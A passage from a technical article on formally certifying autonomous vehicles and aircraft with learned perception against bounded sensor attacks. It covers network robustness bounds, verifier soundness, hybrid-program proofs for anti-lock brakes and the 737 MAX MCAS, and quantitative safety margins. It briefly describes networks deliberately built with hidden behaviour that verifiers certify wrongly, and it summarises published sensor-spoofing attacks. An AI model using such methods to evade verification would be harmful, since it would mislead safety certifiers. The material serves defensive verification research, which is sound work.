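# Certifying the safety of autonomous systems with learned perception under bounded adversarial sensor perturbations

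## What it means to certify safety when sensor readings can be altered

An autonomous vehicle or aircraft acts on an estimate of its situation, such as its distance to the car ahead or its drift from the centreline of a taxiway. In many designs, a neural network computes that estimate from raw sensor data, such as a camera image, an approach called learned perception. A slight change in a neural network's input can cause a large change in its output, and an adversary can cause such changes deliberately. Cao and colleagues, for example, falsified a car's distance measurements by shining a laser into its lidar, a sensor that measures range with light. Certifying such a system means proving mathematically that the vehicle will meet a stated safety requirement however an adversary alters the readings within a stated limit.

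Road tests are a poor substitute for proof. *Relational Analysis of Sensor Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (Xiang, Fulton and Chong, 2021) cites a 2016 calculation by Kalra and colleagues that a self-driving fleet would have to cover hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, before its driving record alone could establish its reliability. Security against an attacker is even harder to establish, because an attacker looks for the cases that ordinary driving seldom produces. A proof covers all the permitted sensor readings at once, but it holds only for a mathematical model of the vehicle and under that model's assumptions.

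### The loop and the safety property

Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, divide such a system into a sensor, a perception network, a controller and the dynamics, meaning the laws by which the vehicle moves. Take a car that approaches an obstacle. Its camera records an image, the network turns the image into an estimated distance, the controller picks an acceleration from that estimate and the car's speed, and the car moves. A fraction of a second later the camera records a new image from a new position. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Bounding Perception Neural Network Uncertainty for Safe Control of Autonomous Systems*, write the cycle as

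y = g(x), x̂ = κ(y), u = π(x̂), ẋ = Ax + Bu,

where x is the true state, y the observation, x̂ the network's estimate, u the controller's action and ẋ the rate at which the state changes (A and B are fixed matrices, for the case where the dynamics are linear). This is a closed loop: each action changes what the camera records next. A wrong estimate therefore does more than spoil one decision, since it also carries the car to a place where it would not otherwise have been.

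A safety property is a statement that the system never enters a specified set of bad states. For the car these are the states with d ≤ 0, where d is the true distance to the obstacle. Xiang and colleagues use a one-dimensional model of such a car, due to Platzer. It moves towards the obstacle at speed v, can accelerate at rate A or brake at rate B, and chooses afresh at least every T seconds. It may always brake, but it may accelerate only if

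2Bd > v² + (A + B)(AT² + 2vT),

which guarantees that after T seconds of acceleration it could still stop in time. The proof of safety rests on a simpler inequality, 2Bd > v², or in words, the distance left exceeds the stopping distance v²/2B. Suppose it holds at the start. Braking leaves the difference between the two sides unchanged, the test protects the inequality during acceleration, and as long as it holds d is positive. A condition that is true at the start and survives every step is an invariant, and Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, name the invariance argument as the method of proof that goes with safety properties.

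All of this assumes that the controller tests the true distance, but with learned perception it tests the network's estimate, d̂.

### Two bounds in different units

The perturbation bound ε limits how far the adversary can change the raw sensor data. A digital camera commonly stores each colour value of each pixel as a number from 0 to 255, and a bound of ε = 2/255 lets the adversary raise or lower each value by up to 2. The adversary may replace the image y with any image y′ for which ‖y′ − y‖∞ ≤ ε, where the ∞-norm is the largest change to any single value.

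The controller receives a value d̂, not pixels. The offset bound o matters for the car's motion because it limits how far d̂ can be from the true physical value d, so that |d̂ − d| ≤ o, in metres. In *Measuring Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems under Sensor Attacks*, Xiang, Lanotte and colleagues (2024) model attacks at this level by letting the sensed value fall anywhere within o of the physical one, without specifying how the attacker alters it.

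There is no fixed rate of exchange between ε and o. Two steps of brightness might move one network's estimate by a centimetre and another's by fifty metres, and the car's equations of motion are no help in finding out which. So a proof that starts from altered pixels has to pass through the network before it can reach the car. The usual bridge is the triangle inequality:

|κ(y′) − d| ≤ |κ(y′) − κ(y)| + |κ(y) − d| ≤ δ + e.

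Here δ bounds how far the perturbation can move the network's output, and e bounds the clean error, which is the estimate's error with no adversary present. If the loop is safe for every offset up to o, and δ + e ≤ o, then the car is safe under attack.

*Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding* (Wang, Huang and Zhu, 2022) uses a bound on perception error to argue that a simulated car is safe. The car follows another and estimates the gap from an image of 24 × 48 pixels. The gap has to stay between 0.5 and 1.9 in the simulator's units. For perturbations of up to ε = 2/255, the paper certifies that the estimate changes by at most δ = 0.0568. The network's error on unperturbed images adds up to 0.0730, which is more than half of the 0.14 that the controller tolerates. The total of 0.1298 is just within that tolerance. The bound δ holds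 for every image in the stated input domain, but 0.0730 is only the largest error measured on a dataset. The error on an image outside the dataset could be larger, and the conclusion that the car is safe would then no longer follow.

### When an error matters

Some sensor errors are harmless. Xiang and colleagues describe a car travelling at 100 km/h that needs 40 metres to stop and starts braking when its sensor reading shows an obstacle 60 metres away. If an adversary adds 10 metres to the reading, the car starts braking 50 metres from the obstacle and still stops 10 metres short of it.

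Whether an error of a given size does harm depends on where the car is. In the one-dimensional model with v = 20 m/s, A = 2 m/s², B = 8 m/s² and T = 0.1 s, the controller's test permits acceleration at any distance beyond about 27.5 metres. An estimate one metre too long doesn't change the test's outcome at 60 metres, but at 27 metres it makes the test wrongly permit acceleration. If the car then accelerates for a tenth of a second, it has 24.99 metres left but needs 25.5 metres to stop from its new speed of 20.2 m/s. A designer who knows o can prevent this by using d̂ − o instead of d̂ in the test, since the true distance is never smaller than d̂ − o, but the car then brakes earlier than necessary when nobody is attacking it.

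Keeping the offset within its bound is sufficient for safety but seldom necessary. When Wang and colleagues raised the perturbation to 5/255 in the car-following simulation, the estimate's offset sometimes exceeded the bound of 0.14, but they saw no unsafe states. At 10/255, about 17% of the simulations reached an unsafe state.

A correct classification may not be enough for safety. Suppose a network only labels each image "obstacle" or "clear road", and someone has proved that no perturbation within ε can change the label. The car's stopping condition depends on d and v, and the label contains neither. A car that needs 25 metres to stop will hit an obstacle that it correctly detects at 20 metres. Having the same network also output a distance doesn't help, because a perturbation can change that distance from 27 metres to 28 without changing the label. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification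 of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar criticism of the label-based properties that most network verification targets. An adaptive cruise control should respond to similar inputs with similar actions, and a property about labels at one input cannot express that requirement.

### One run, or two runs compared

A trace is the sequence of states a system passes through in one run. A trace property is a set of traces, and a system satisfies the property if all of the system's traces belong to the set. "The car never reaches d ≤ 0" is a trace property because a recording of a single run is enough to check whether that run complies.

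One possible requirement is that an attack on the camera never shifts the car's stopping point by more than one metre. Checking this requires two runs from the same start, one attacked and one not. The requirement is a relational property, a statement about how two or more runs compare. Clarkson and Schneider define a more general class, which they named hyperproperties, as sets of sets of traces, so whether a system satisfies a hyperproperty depends on its entire set of runs. In *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, Finkbeiner (2025) classes the engineer's notion of robustness as a hyperproperty: the guarantee that a disturbance will not push a system far from its expected course.

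A dangerous car can satisfy a relational property. If the car hits an obstacle when there is no attack, and an attack moves the point of impact by ten centimetres, the car still meets the one-metre requirement. Relational proofs therefore establish safety only when combined with a separate proof about the unattacked system. Robust safety is conditional in this way, since it means that the attacked system is safe if the unattacked one is. One way to prove it is self-composition, which merges two renamed copies of a program into one so that a tool for single programs can analyse both.

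### Local and global robustness

The same division runs through the study of the network itself. Local robustness concerns one given input. Fix an image y; the network κ is locally robust there, with bound δ, if

for all y′: ‖y′ − y‖∞ ≤ ε implies |κ(y′) − κ(y)| ≤ δ.

For a classifier the conclusion is instead that the top-scoring label stays the same. Global robustness drops the fixed image and lets both inputs range over a whole domain D:

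for all y, y′ in D: ‖y′ − y‖∞ ≤ ε implies |κ(y′) − κ(y)| ≤ δ.

This compares two executions of the network, neither of them known in advance, which makes it a relational property.

A local certificate covers only the image it was computed for, so a moving car cannot certify in advance the images it will record over the next three seconds. According to Wang and colleagues, even approximate local certification is too slow to run on board most practical systems. A global certificate takes one long computation before deployment and then covers every image in D. However, it is much harder to compute, and it is pessimistic because the worst pair of images in D determines δ for all the others. If D is defined only by a range for each pixel, that pair may not resemble anything a camera would record.

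### What a verifier guarantees

A verifier is a program that takes a network and a property and returns "true", "false" or "unknown". *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the two standard definitions. If V(P) is the verifier's answer on property P, the verifier is sound if V(P) = true implies that P holds, and complete if P holding implies that V(P) = true. Neither guarantee is of much use alone, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound and one that always returns "true" is complete. Safety certification requires soundness, because a sound verifier never passes an unsafe system. If it is incomplete, it may still fail to prove that a safe system is safe, or raise a false alarm by reporting a violation that does not occur in the real network.

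Soundness proofs also assume an ideal network that computes with real numbers. The deployed network rounds, so its output can depend on the order of operations. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ comes to 0 when computed from left to right with downward rounding, but 1 if the subtraction comes before the addition of 1. Szász and colleagues exploited this by building networks with hidden behaviour that appears only in a particular computing environment, and every verifier they tested certified bounds that the deployed network broke. A certificate for the ideal network therefore does not formally cover the deployed one, although the networks in this study were malicious by design and the result does not show that other networks commonly misbehave in this way.

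Verifiers have ordinary bugs too. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that eight of the thirteen main-track tools gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked the required counterexample. The counts range from one for the winner, α,β-CROWN, which solved 3,164 instances, to 955 for an unfinished first-time entry.

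A certificate of this kind is a theorem about a model, not a regulator's permission to drive or fly. In a benchmark description included by Ladner and colleagues, the aircraft equipment maker Collins Aerospace treats assessing a network's correctness and robustness as one step towards approval by the certification authorities.

### How bounds pass through a network

Most of these networks alternate weighted sums with the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a non-linear function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero: relu(z) = max(0, z). The verifier passes whole ranges of values through the layers because it has to bound the output over infinitely many inputs and cannot try them one at a time.

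Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a network of two hidden neurons:

h₁ = relu(a + 0.5b), h₂ = relu(−0.5a + b), output = relu(h₁ − h₂).

Let the unperturbed input be a = b = 0 and let ε = 0.1, so that a and b each lie between −0.1 and 0.1. The simplest method is interval arithmetic. Both weighted sums lie in [−0.15, 0.15], so h₁ and h₂ lie in [0, 0.15], and the output is at most 0.15 − 0 = 0.15. This bound is sound but loose, because h₁ reaches 0.15 only when a and b both equal 0.1, and h₂ is then 0.05, not 0. Interval arithmetic ignores that both neurons depend on the same two inputs, and the resulting error compounds in deeper networks. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) gives a toy network for which interval arithmetic yields an output range of [−56, 32], while the true range is [−33.0, 18.89].

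Linear bounds keep the dependence. *Certified but Private* (2026) sets out the standard pair of lines that enclose a ReLU whose input z may be negative or positive. Above, the line joins the function's values at the two ends of the range, which over [−0.15, 0.15] gives relu(z) ≤ 0.5z + 0.075. Below, any line αz with a slope α between 0 and 1 will do. Now put the upper line in for h₁ and the lower line in for h₂, and write everything in terms of the inputs:

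h₁ − h₂ ≤ 0.5(a + 0.5b) + 0.075 − α(−0.5a + b) = (0.5 + 0.5α)a + (0.25 − α)b + 0.075.

The right-hand side is linear in a and b, so its maximum is at a corner of the input range and is easy to compute. With α = 0 the maximum is 0.15, no better than the interval bound, and with α = 1 it is 0.25, which is too loose to be useful. With α = 0.25 the term in b vanishes and the bound drops to 0.1375. The final ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged, so 0.1375 also bounds the output. (Wang and colleagues also enclose the last ReLU between lines and get 0.144.) According to *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026), intervals are the fastest and least precise of these methods, while α-CROWN and related methods use gradient descent to search for good slopes.

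The exact maximum is 0.125, at a = 0.1 and b = 0.05. A verifier can reach it by splitting the problem into four cases, according to whether each hidden neuron's input is negative or positive. In each case h₁ and h₂ are linear, so they no longer need enclosing lines. This method is called branch and bound, and the best tools in the 2026 competition combine it with linear bounds on graphics processors. Each split can double the number of cases, so in a network with thousands of undecided neurons the verifier can split only some of them. If the bounds are still too loose when time runs out, it returns "unknown".

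### Three places for a proof

One can analyze the network alone and prove a value of δ, as above. Verification tools mostly do this, and the competition's benchmarks include an image classifier with 138 million parameters. To prove global robustness, the same methods have to bound the difference between the outputs of two copies of the network, which is harder. Either result covers only the network's estimates, so a conclusion about the car must also account for the clean error and the controller.

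Alternatively, the proof can take in the whole loop before deployment. The usual object of study is the reachable set, all the states that the system can get into from given starting states under the allowed disturbances. For linear dynamics and a linear controller u = Kx̂, Wang and colleagues in their 2021 paper compute it step by step:

Xₖ₊₁ = (A_d + B_d K)Xₖ ⊕ (−B_d K)[−o, o] ⊕ EW.

Xₖ contains every state possible after k steps, A_d and B_d describe the dynamics over one time step, EW is the set of effects of outside disturbances, and ⊕ adds every element of one set to every element of the other. If no Xₖ contains an unsafe state, the system is safe over the steps checked. Four stable controllers were tested on a model of an electric motor, all with the same estimation error of ±0.05. Verification over fifteen steps succeeded for three of them and failed for the fourth. The same perception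 bound can therefore be enough to prove one controller safe but not another, although the failed proof does not show that the fourth controller is unsafe. The experiment assumed the error bound and did not derive it from a camera or network.

Supplying that missing part is the hard step because the loop contains a sensor, and no simple formula maps a car's position to the image its camera will record. Watson and colleagues sort existing approaches into three groups. Some researchers model the sensor mathematically, or train a second network to imitate it, and then verify the perception network that processes its output. Others write a contract, a condition on the estimates that would be enough for safety, and treat meeting it as a separate problem. A third group replaces both the sensor and the network with a table of error probabilities measured on data. This method scales to networks of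 any size, but it gives a probability of failure, whereas the others aim for a guarantee.

Finally, the system can compute a proof during operation, when the actual image is available. A local bound around that image is then enough, and it is usually much tighter than a bound over all images. A safety filter, which replaces the controller's action at run time when that action could lead to an unsafe state, can use such a bound at every step. The computation must finish before the next action is due, so it would have a tenth of a second in the car-following simulation.

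## A braking system and an airliner's trim control: proofs that compare attacked and unattacked runs

In their 2021 paper, Xiang and colleagues introduced robust safety, the property that an attacked system is safe if the unattacked one is. They applied it to anti-lock brakes and to flight software that contributed to two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and they proved a closely related property for a car with a shared data bus. Their attacker controls some of the sensors and can make them report any value. Humphreys and colleagues spoofed GPS signals to pull a yacht's autopilot off course, and Son and colleagues disturbed a quadcopter's gyroscopes until it crashed. The model represents both attacks as variables with false values, regardless of the method.

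### A car written as a program

The proofs need a model that includes both software and physical motion. Hybrid programs provide one. They are built from a few constructs:

- x := e gives the variable x the value of e, and x := ∗ gives it an arbitrary real value.
- ?F lets the run continue if the condition F is true and discards the run otherwise.
- x′ = e & F lets x change according to a differential equation, for any length of time during which F stays true.
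- α; β does α and then β, α ∪ β does one or the other, and α∗ repeats α any number of times, including zero.

In this notation, Platzer's car, which drives towards an obstacle and may accelerate only if it could still stop in time, becomes:

accel = ?(2Bd > v² + (A + B)(AT² + 2vT)); a := A

brake = a := −B

ctrl = (accel ∪ brake); t := 0

plant = d′ = −v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & (v ≥ 0 and t ≤ T)

The expression (ctrl; plant)∗ models the whole car as a repeated cycle of a controller decision followed by a period of motion. The symbol ∪ leaves open which option the car takes, so the model covers every controller that accelerates only when the test permits it.

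Differential dynamic logic adds statements about such programs. The formula [P]F means that F is true after every possible run of P. Safety of the car is then the formula

pre → [(ctrl; plant)∗] post,

where the precondition pre is A ≥ 0, B ≥ 0 and 2Bd > v², and the postcondition post is d > 0. A stretch of motion may end at any moment up to T, so "after every run" also covers all the moments between two decisions. KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for this logic, automates much of the work of proving such formulas.

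### Where the attack enters

In the program above, d is both the true distance and the number that the controller tests. An attack on a sensor makes these two differ, so Xiang and colleagues give each quantity a physical variable (dₚ, vₚ) and a sensed one (dₛ, vₛ):

ctrl = vₛ := vₚ; dₛ := dₚ; (accel ∪ brake); t := 0

The controller's test now uses the sensed values, while the equations of motion and the safety condition use the physical ones. An attack on a set S of sensors is modeled by the same program, except that every assignment to a variable in S assigns an arbitrary value. If the attacker controls the speedometer, for example, vₛ := vₚ becomes vₛ := ∗. The attacker can pick a new false value in every cycle.

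This attack can make the car crash. With A = 2 m/s², B = 8 m/s² and T = 0.1 s, a speedometer reading of 0 reduces the test to dₛ > 0.0125 metres. A car travelling at 20 m/s, which needs 25 metres to stop, may then keep accelerating until it is about a centimetre from the obstacle.

### Robust safety

A program P is safe if pre → [P] post is true in every state. Write Attacked(P, S) for the program under an attack on S. P is robustly safe under that attack if

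P is safe ⇒ Attacked(P, S) is safe,

with the same precondition and postcondition on both sides. The car is not robustly safe against an attack on its speedometer, since it is safe with honest sensors and can crash with a false one.

The definition is an implication, so a system that is unsafe even without an attack, such as a car whose controller never brakes, satisfies it automatically.

The implication is useful because one can sometimes prove it without knowing whether its left-hand side is true. If everything the attacked system can do was already possible without the attack, then the attack has not made the system less safe, however safe it was before. For an aircraft whose physics is too complicated for a proof, engineers could support the left-hand side with other evidence, such as flight tests, and prove only the implication.

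### Equivalence on chosen variables

Xiang and colleagues define an equivalence between programs to make "already possible without the attack" precise. Two states are equivalent on a set H of variables if each variable in H has the same value in both. Two looping programs α∗ and β∗ are equivalent on H if every run of either one has a matching run of the other. That is, for any number n of cycles and any run of α∗ through states ω₀, ω₁, …, ωₙ, β∗ has a run through states ν₀, ν₁, …, νₙ such that ωₖ and νₖ are equivalent on H for every k, and the same holds with α and β exchanged. The definition compares runs cycle by cycle, assuming that a false sensor value does not change how often the controller acts.

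Let H contain all the variables that occur in pre and post. The central theorem is that if P and Attacked(P, S) are equivalent on H, then P is robustly safe under the attack. The proof is short. Suppose P is safe but some attacked run starts with pre true and ends with post false. By equivalence, P has an unattacked run that agrees with it on H at the start and at the end. The unattacked run therefore also starts with pre true and ends with post false, which contradicts the safety of P. (Only one direction of the equivalence is needed, from attacked runs to unattacked ones.)

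Equivalence can also be a goal in its own right. If H consists of variables that no attacker should be able to influence, such as a car's speed, the paper calls equivalence on H "robustness of high-integrity state."

The converse of the theorem is false. The paper's counterexample is the program

P = (b := 1; a := b)∗

with precondition a > 0, postcondition b > 0 and an attack on a. Under attack the program is (b := 1; a := ∗)∗. An attacked run can end a cycle with a = 7, whereas without the attack a is always 1 after a cycle, so the two programs are not equivalent on {a, b}. But b is 1 after every cycle in both, and the postcondition depends on nothing else. Strictly speaking, the example needs a small repair. The loop may run zero times, and a start with a = 1 and b = −1 meets the precondition and violates the postcondition, so P itself is unsafe and robust safety holds only automatically.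 With b > 0 added to the precondition, the example works as intended.

A failed equivalence proof is no evidence that an attack is dangerous, because the proof also fails for a car that brakes later under attack but still stops in time.

### Decomposition, and brakes with three sensors

An attack often changes only a line or two of a program. Decomposition therefore lets one prove equivalence for just the part that the attack changes, then extend it to the whole system with five rules.

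1. Every program is equivalent to itself on any set H.
2. Programs that are equivalent on a set are equivalent on each of its subsets.
3. One may enlarge H by variables that occur in neither program.
4. If A is equivalent to B on H, and C to D on H, then (A; C) is equivalent to (B; D) on H, provided that H contains every variable that C and D read.
5. If A is equivalent to B on H, then A∗ is equivalent to B∗ on H, provided that H contains every variable that A and B read.

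The provisos are there because a later piece of program can behave differently as soon as one of its inputs differs.

The anti-lock braking system shows the rules at work. Such a system releases the brake on a wheel that is about to lock, because a locked wheel loses its grip on the road. The model has a single wheel of radius R. From the sensed vehicle speed vₛ and the sensed rotation speed wₛ of the wheel, the controller computes the slip ratio

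λ = (vₛ − wₛR)/vₛ,

which is 0 for a freely rolling wheel and 1 for a locked one. It compares λ with a reference value and switches the braking torque between 0 and 1,200. The safety condition is that the wheel must still be turning, with wₚ ≥ 1, whenever the vehicle's speed is above 25.

Shoukry and colleagues had shown that a thin electromagnetic actuator near a wheel-speed sensor can cancel the true signal and inject a false one. In the model this is wₛ := ∗. With only one sensor, the attacker can make a locked wheel look like a rolling one, and the safety of the unattacked brakes no longer implies anything about the attacked ones. The remedy is to install three sensors and let them vote:

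w₁ := wₚ; w₂ := wₚ; w₃ := wₚ; if w₁ = w₂ or w₁ = w₃ then wₛ := w₁ else wₛ := w₂

Suppose the attacker controls w₁. If the false value differs from both of the others, the vote selects w₂, which is correct. If it matches one of them, it is the true speed. If the attacker controls w₂ or w₃ instead, w₁ still agrees with the other unattacked sensor, so the vote selects w₁. In every case wₛ = wₚ after the vote, so the attacked vote is equivalent to the unattacked one on {wₛ, wₚ}. Rule 3 adds the other variables that the rest of the loop reads. Rules 1 and 4 extend the equivalence to the rest of the loop, rule 5 extends it to repeated iterations, and rule 2 reduces the set to wₚ and vₚ, the variables in the precondition and postcondition. By the theorem, the brakes are robustly safe if at most one sensor is under attack.

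The proof is easy because it doesn't depend on how the controller brakes, but this also means that it holds for brakes that don't work. The model printed by Xiang and colleagues is an example. It applies full torque when the slip is above the reference value and none when the slip is below, which is the reverse of what an anti-lock system should do and of the paper's own description. The precondition also allows a vehicle at speed 100 with a wheel that is not turning, so the safety condition can be false before the controller acts. The unattacked model is therefore unsafe, and by the letter of the definition even the one-sensor version is robustly safe, although the paper states the opposite. The equivalence for the three-sensor vote still holds, because it doesn't depend on the braking rule or the precondition. It would also hold for a corrected model, but someone would still have to prove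 that the corrected brakes are safe without an attack, which the paper assumes.

A more practical weakness is that the vote tests for exact equality, and real sensors are noisy. Suppose the true speed is 50, the unattacked sensors read w₁ = 50.1 and w₃ = 49.9, and the attacker sets w₂ to 0. Neither w₂ nor w₃ equals w₁, so the vote selects the false reading, w₂. The median of the three readings, here 49.9, avoids this because it always lies within the range of the two unattacked readings if only one is false. But then wₛ differs slightly from wₚ, and exact equivalence no longer holds.

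### The 737 MAX before and after the repair

The engines of the Boeing 737 MAX are larger than those of its predecessor and sit further forward, which affects how the nose pitches at a high angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air). Boeing compensated with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. In manual flight with the flaps up, MCAS turns the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down whenever the measured angle exceeds a threshold. The original version relied on one sensor. The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), found that false data from a single sensor activated MCAS in both accidents, in October 2018 and March 2019. If the pilots countered with the electric trim switches while the false reading persisted, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later. The House Transportation Committee (2020) concluded that multiple factors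 led to the crashes and that MCAS was a key factor in both.

Xiang and colleagues chose this case because the methods available in 2021 could not produce a direct safety proof. Their model describes only how MCAS gets its input, leaving the flight dynamics, the response of MCAS and even the safety condition unspecified. In each cycle, one of the two sensors reports the true angle, the other reports an arbitrary value, and MCAS may receive either reading. To model Boeing's repair, they add a check that sends MCAS 0, a value at which it should not act, if the two readings differ. They conclude that the original design is not robustly safe against an attack on a sensor and that the repaired one is.

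The table gives the angles that MCAS can receive in each situation.

| Sensors | Without the comparison | With the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Both correct | The true angle | The true angle |
| One arbitrary | Any value | The true angle or 0 |
| Both arbitrary | Any value | Any value |

When an attacker controls only one sensor, the comparison prevents a false reading from triggering MCAS, though the reading can switch MCAS off. An attacker who controls both can make them agree on any false angle, so the comparison gives no protection.

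The equivalence proof is less convincing than this table. In the paper's unattacked program, one sensor is already arbitrary. A formal attack on the left sensor makes it arbitrary in every cycle, including those in which the right one is arbitrary too. Both can then be wrong at once, and the claimed equivalence fails. The equivalence holds if at most one sensor may be wrong in the attacked system, but then the attacked and unattacked systems behave identically with or without the comparison. It also fails if both sensors are correct in the unattacked program, because MCAS would then receive a false 0 only under attack.

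The proof now shows only that if the repaired aircraft is safe even when MCAS may drop out in any cycle, it is also safe with one sensor under attack. That condition cannot be taken for granted, because the FAA says the aircraft needs MCAS, or something comparable, to meet the handling rules. Flight tests might not be enough to establish it. Sensor faults are rare, so few test flights would include MCAS dropping out just when it is needed, but an attacker could make this happen every time. Equivalence requires only that a matching unattacked run be possible, however improbable.

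The software that Boeing installed stops MCAS from using readings that differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It allows smaller differences because two real sensors would hardly ever agree exactly. Boeing based the limit on sensor tolerances and on brief differences in airflow between the two sides of the fuselage. A false reading within 5.5 degrees of the true one can therefore pass the check and reach MCAS. Boeing also reduced the harm that a false activation can do. MCAS now acts only once each time the measured angle rises above the activation threshold, and it stops moving the stabiliser before the pilots lose adequate control of the aircraft's pitch.

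### Self-composition

Decomposition works well when the false value disappears early, as in a vote. If the value spreads further through the program, Xiang and colleagues use self-composition, a technique from information security for checking that a secret input cannot influence a public output. An analyst makes two copies of a program with separate variable names and runs one after the other, with the same public inputs but different secret ones. The analyst then proves that the public outputs agree. For sensor attacks, one copy is the unattacked system and the other is the attacked one.

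Hybrid programs raise two difficulties that ordinary deterministic programs do not. The first is the open choice accel ∪ brake. If one copy accelerated while the other braked, the two cars would drift apart for a reason that has nothing to do with the attack. The remedy is to store the choice in a new variable c and hand its value to the second copy:

c := ∗; (if c then accel else brake); c₁ := c; (if c₁ then accel₁ else brake₁)

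The subscript 1 marks the attacked copy. Arbitrary assignments that the attacker cannot influence get the same treatment.

The other difficulty is that a stretch of motion can last for any time up to T, and the two cars would also diverge if one moved for longer than the other. The composed program therefore runs the two controllers one after the other but merges the two cars' differential equations into a single system, so that both cars move for the same time. Constants such as A and B need no second copy.

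One then chooses a set η of variables, writes eq for the statement that each of them has the same value in both copies, and proves

eq → [composed program] eq.

If the variables agree at the start, they agree after every cycle. By a soundness theorem, this implies that P and Attacked(P, S) are equivalent on η and on all its subsets. The paper's first example is a car with a thermostat and an attacker who controls the cabin thermometer. Here eq means that the attacked and unattacked cars have the same speed and the same distance to the obstacle. A proof of the formula in KeYmaera X shows that a false cabin temperature cannot affect how the car drives.

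The method applies only to programs of the form (ctrl; plant)∗, and η may not include an attacked sensor, because its values will differ between the copies. Requiring equal durations also rules out attacks that change the timing of the control loop, for example by overloading the processor.

Forcing both copies to make the same choices assumes that the attacker can't influence those choices. In a car with a human driver, it is reasonable to assume that how the driver uses the pedals doesn't depend on the thermometer. In an autonomous car, software makes the decision, and if that software reads the thermometer, forcing both copies to decide alike assumes what the proof was meant to show. The model must then specify the decision rule instead of leaving the choice open.

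The last restriction is that a false sensor value must never stop a run that could continue with the true value, or allow a run to continue that the true value would stop. Suppose the controller contains the test ?s > 0 on an attacked sensor s, and the true value is −1. The unattacked copy stops at the test, while the attacked copy, with s = 5, would continue and might do harm. The composed program has a run only if both copies do, so it omits the harmful run and the proof would wrongly succeed. To prevent this, every test on an attacked value, or on anything computed from one, must be part of a choice that covers all cases. The thermostat meets this requirement because it has separate branches for temperatures above, below and equal to the target. The condition that limits the motion must not depend on attacked values or anything computed from them.

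### A thermostat on the car's data bus

In the thermostat example, the temperature and the driving commands don't interact, but in a real car they may travel over the same wires. The third case study adds a bus that carries one message per cycle, with a value and a header that is 0 for an acceleration command and 1 for a temperature command. The driving software first puts its new acceleration on the bus, either A or −B. If this equals the acceleration already in force, the thermostat may overwrite it with its own command and set the header to 1. A receiver then reads the header and passes the value to the drive or to the thermostat. The worry is that a heating command of 1 could be applied as an acceleration of 1 m/s².

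Splitting this program between the sender and the receiver would not work, because the receiver reads the value on the bus, which can differ between the attacked and the unattacked run. Self-composition works, but eq must now state that a = a₁ as well as that the speeds and distances are equal, because the car keeps its previous acceleration when the thermostat has the bus. If the new acceleration differs from the old one, it is sent on the bus in both copies. If it is the same, the thermostat may get the bus in only one copy, but both cars keep the same acceleration. Xiang and colleagues also proved this formula in KeYmaera X, and it follows that an attack on the thermometer has no effect on the car's speed.

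### When the controller needs the attacked sensor

The thermometer has no bearing on the car's motion, and the vote restores the true wheel speed before the controller uses it. Exact equivalence seldom holds when an attacked sensor does affect the motion and its reading is not corrected first. Suppose a car's controller sets the acceleration to 0.1 × (dₛ − 30), in metres and seconds, and its only distance sensor reads one centimetre too much. The car accelerates by an extra 0.001 m/s², and after one 0.1-second cycle its speed differs from that of the unattacked car by 0.0001 m/s. The difference is harmless, but the speeds are no longer equal, so the equivalence is false and the theorem does not apply. Equivalence would fail in the same way if the error were fifty metres. For attacks limited to an offset, Xiang and colleagues later replaced the yes-or-no property with a measure of how much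 safety remains.

None of these models contains a neural network or a camera image for one to read. In the unattacked programs, the sensed value equals the physical one (dₛ := dₚ), so the clean error is zero. The attacked programs do cover networks crudely, because an arbitrary sensed value includes anything a network could output under any perturbation. If a camera network controlled only the cabin temperature, it could replace the thermometer in the data bus proof without anyone having to analyse its weights.

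For a network that estimates the distance to an obstacle, assuming that an attack can produce any output is far too pessimistic. If the estimate could be anything, no controller that relied on it alone could both drive up to the obstacle and guarantee stopping in time. A vote among three networks wouldn't restore exact equivalence between the attacked and unattacked runs, because their estimates would almost never match to the last digit. If all three used the same camera, a single altered image could also corrupt all three estimates.

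## A cooling system and an approaching car: measuring the safety lost to a bounded attack

An error of one centimetre in a distance reading breaks the exact equivalence between attacked and unattacked runs, even if it does no harm. In *Measuring Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems under Sensor Attacks* (*Nonlinear Analysis: Hybrid Systems*, 2025), Xiang and colleagues replace the yes-or-no verdict with a number. They limit how far an attacker can shift a reading, measure how close the system comes to an unsafe state with and without the attack, and compare the two. They still write their systems as hybrid programs, the models of software and physical motion used in the brake and aircraft proofs.

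### An attacker limited to an offset

An unlimited attack on a distance sensor replaces its reading with an arbitrary value, dₛ := ∗. The bounded attack adds a test:

dₛ := ∗; ?(|dₛ − dₚ| ≤ o)

The program picks an arbitrary reading and discards the run unless that reading lies within the offset bound o of the physical value dₚ. With o = 0 the reading equals the physical value, and as o grows the model approaches the unlimited attack. The attacker can choose a new error in every cycle, in either direction, or leave the reading unchanged. A proof against this attacker therefore covers a constant bias, a slow drift and an error that appears only at the worst moment.

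### Two safety margins

Both margins use a signed distance between a state and a condition. If the state satisfies the condition, the signed distance is the distance to the nearest state that violates it. If the state violates the condition, the signed distance is minus the distance to the nearest state that satisfies it. For the condition "at most 105 degrees", a temperature of 101 has a signed distance of 4, and 107 has a signed distance of −2.

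Forward quantitative safety concerns where runs can end. It is the smallest signed distance to the postcondition among all the states that a program P can reach from a permitted start:

F(P) = inf { Dist(s, post) : P can reach s from a state where pre is true }

The infimum, inf, is the smallest distance if there is one, and otherwise the value that the distances approach from above. These reachable states form the strongest postcondition of P, which is the most precise true statement about where its runs can end.

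Backward quantitative safety concerns where runs can begin. The formula [P] post, called the weakest precondition, is true in exactly those states from which every run of P ends with the postcondition true. Backward safety is the smallest signed distance from a permitted start to that condition:

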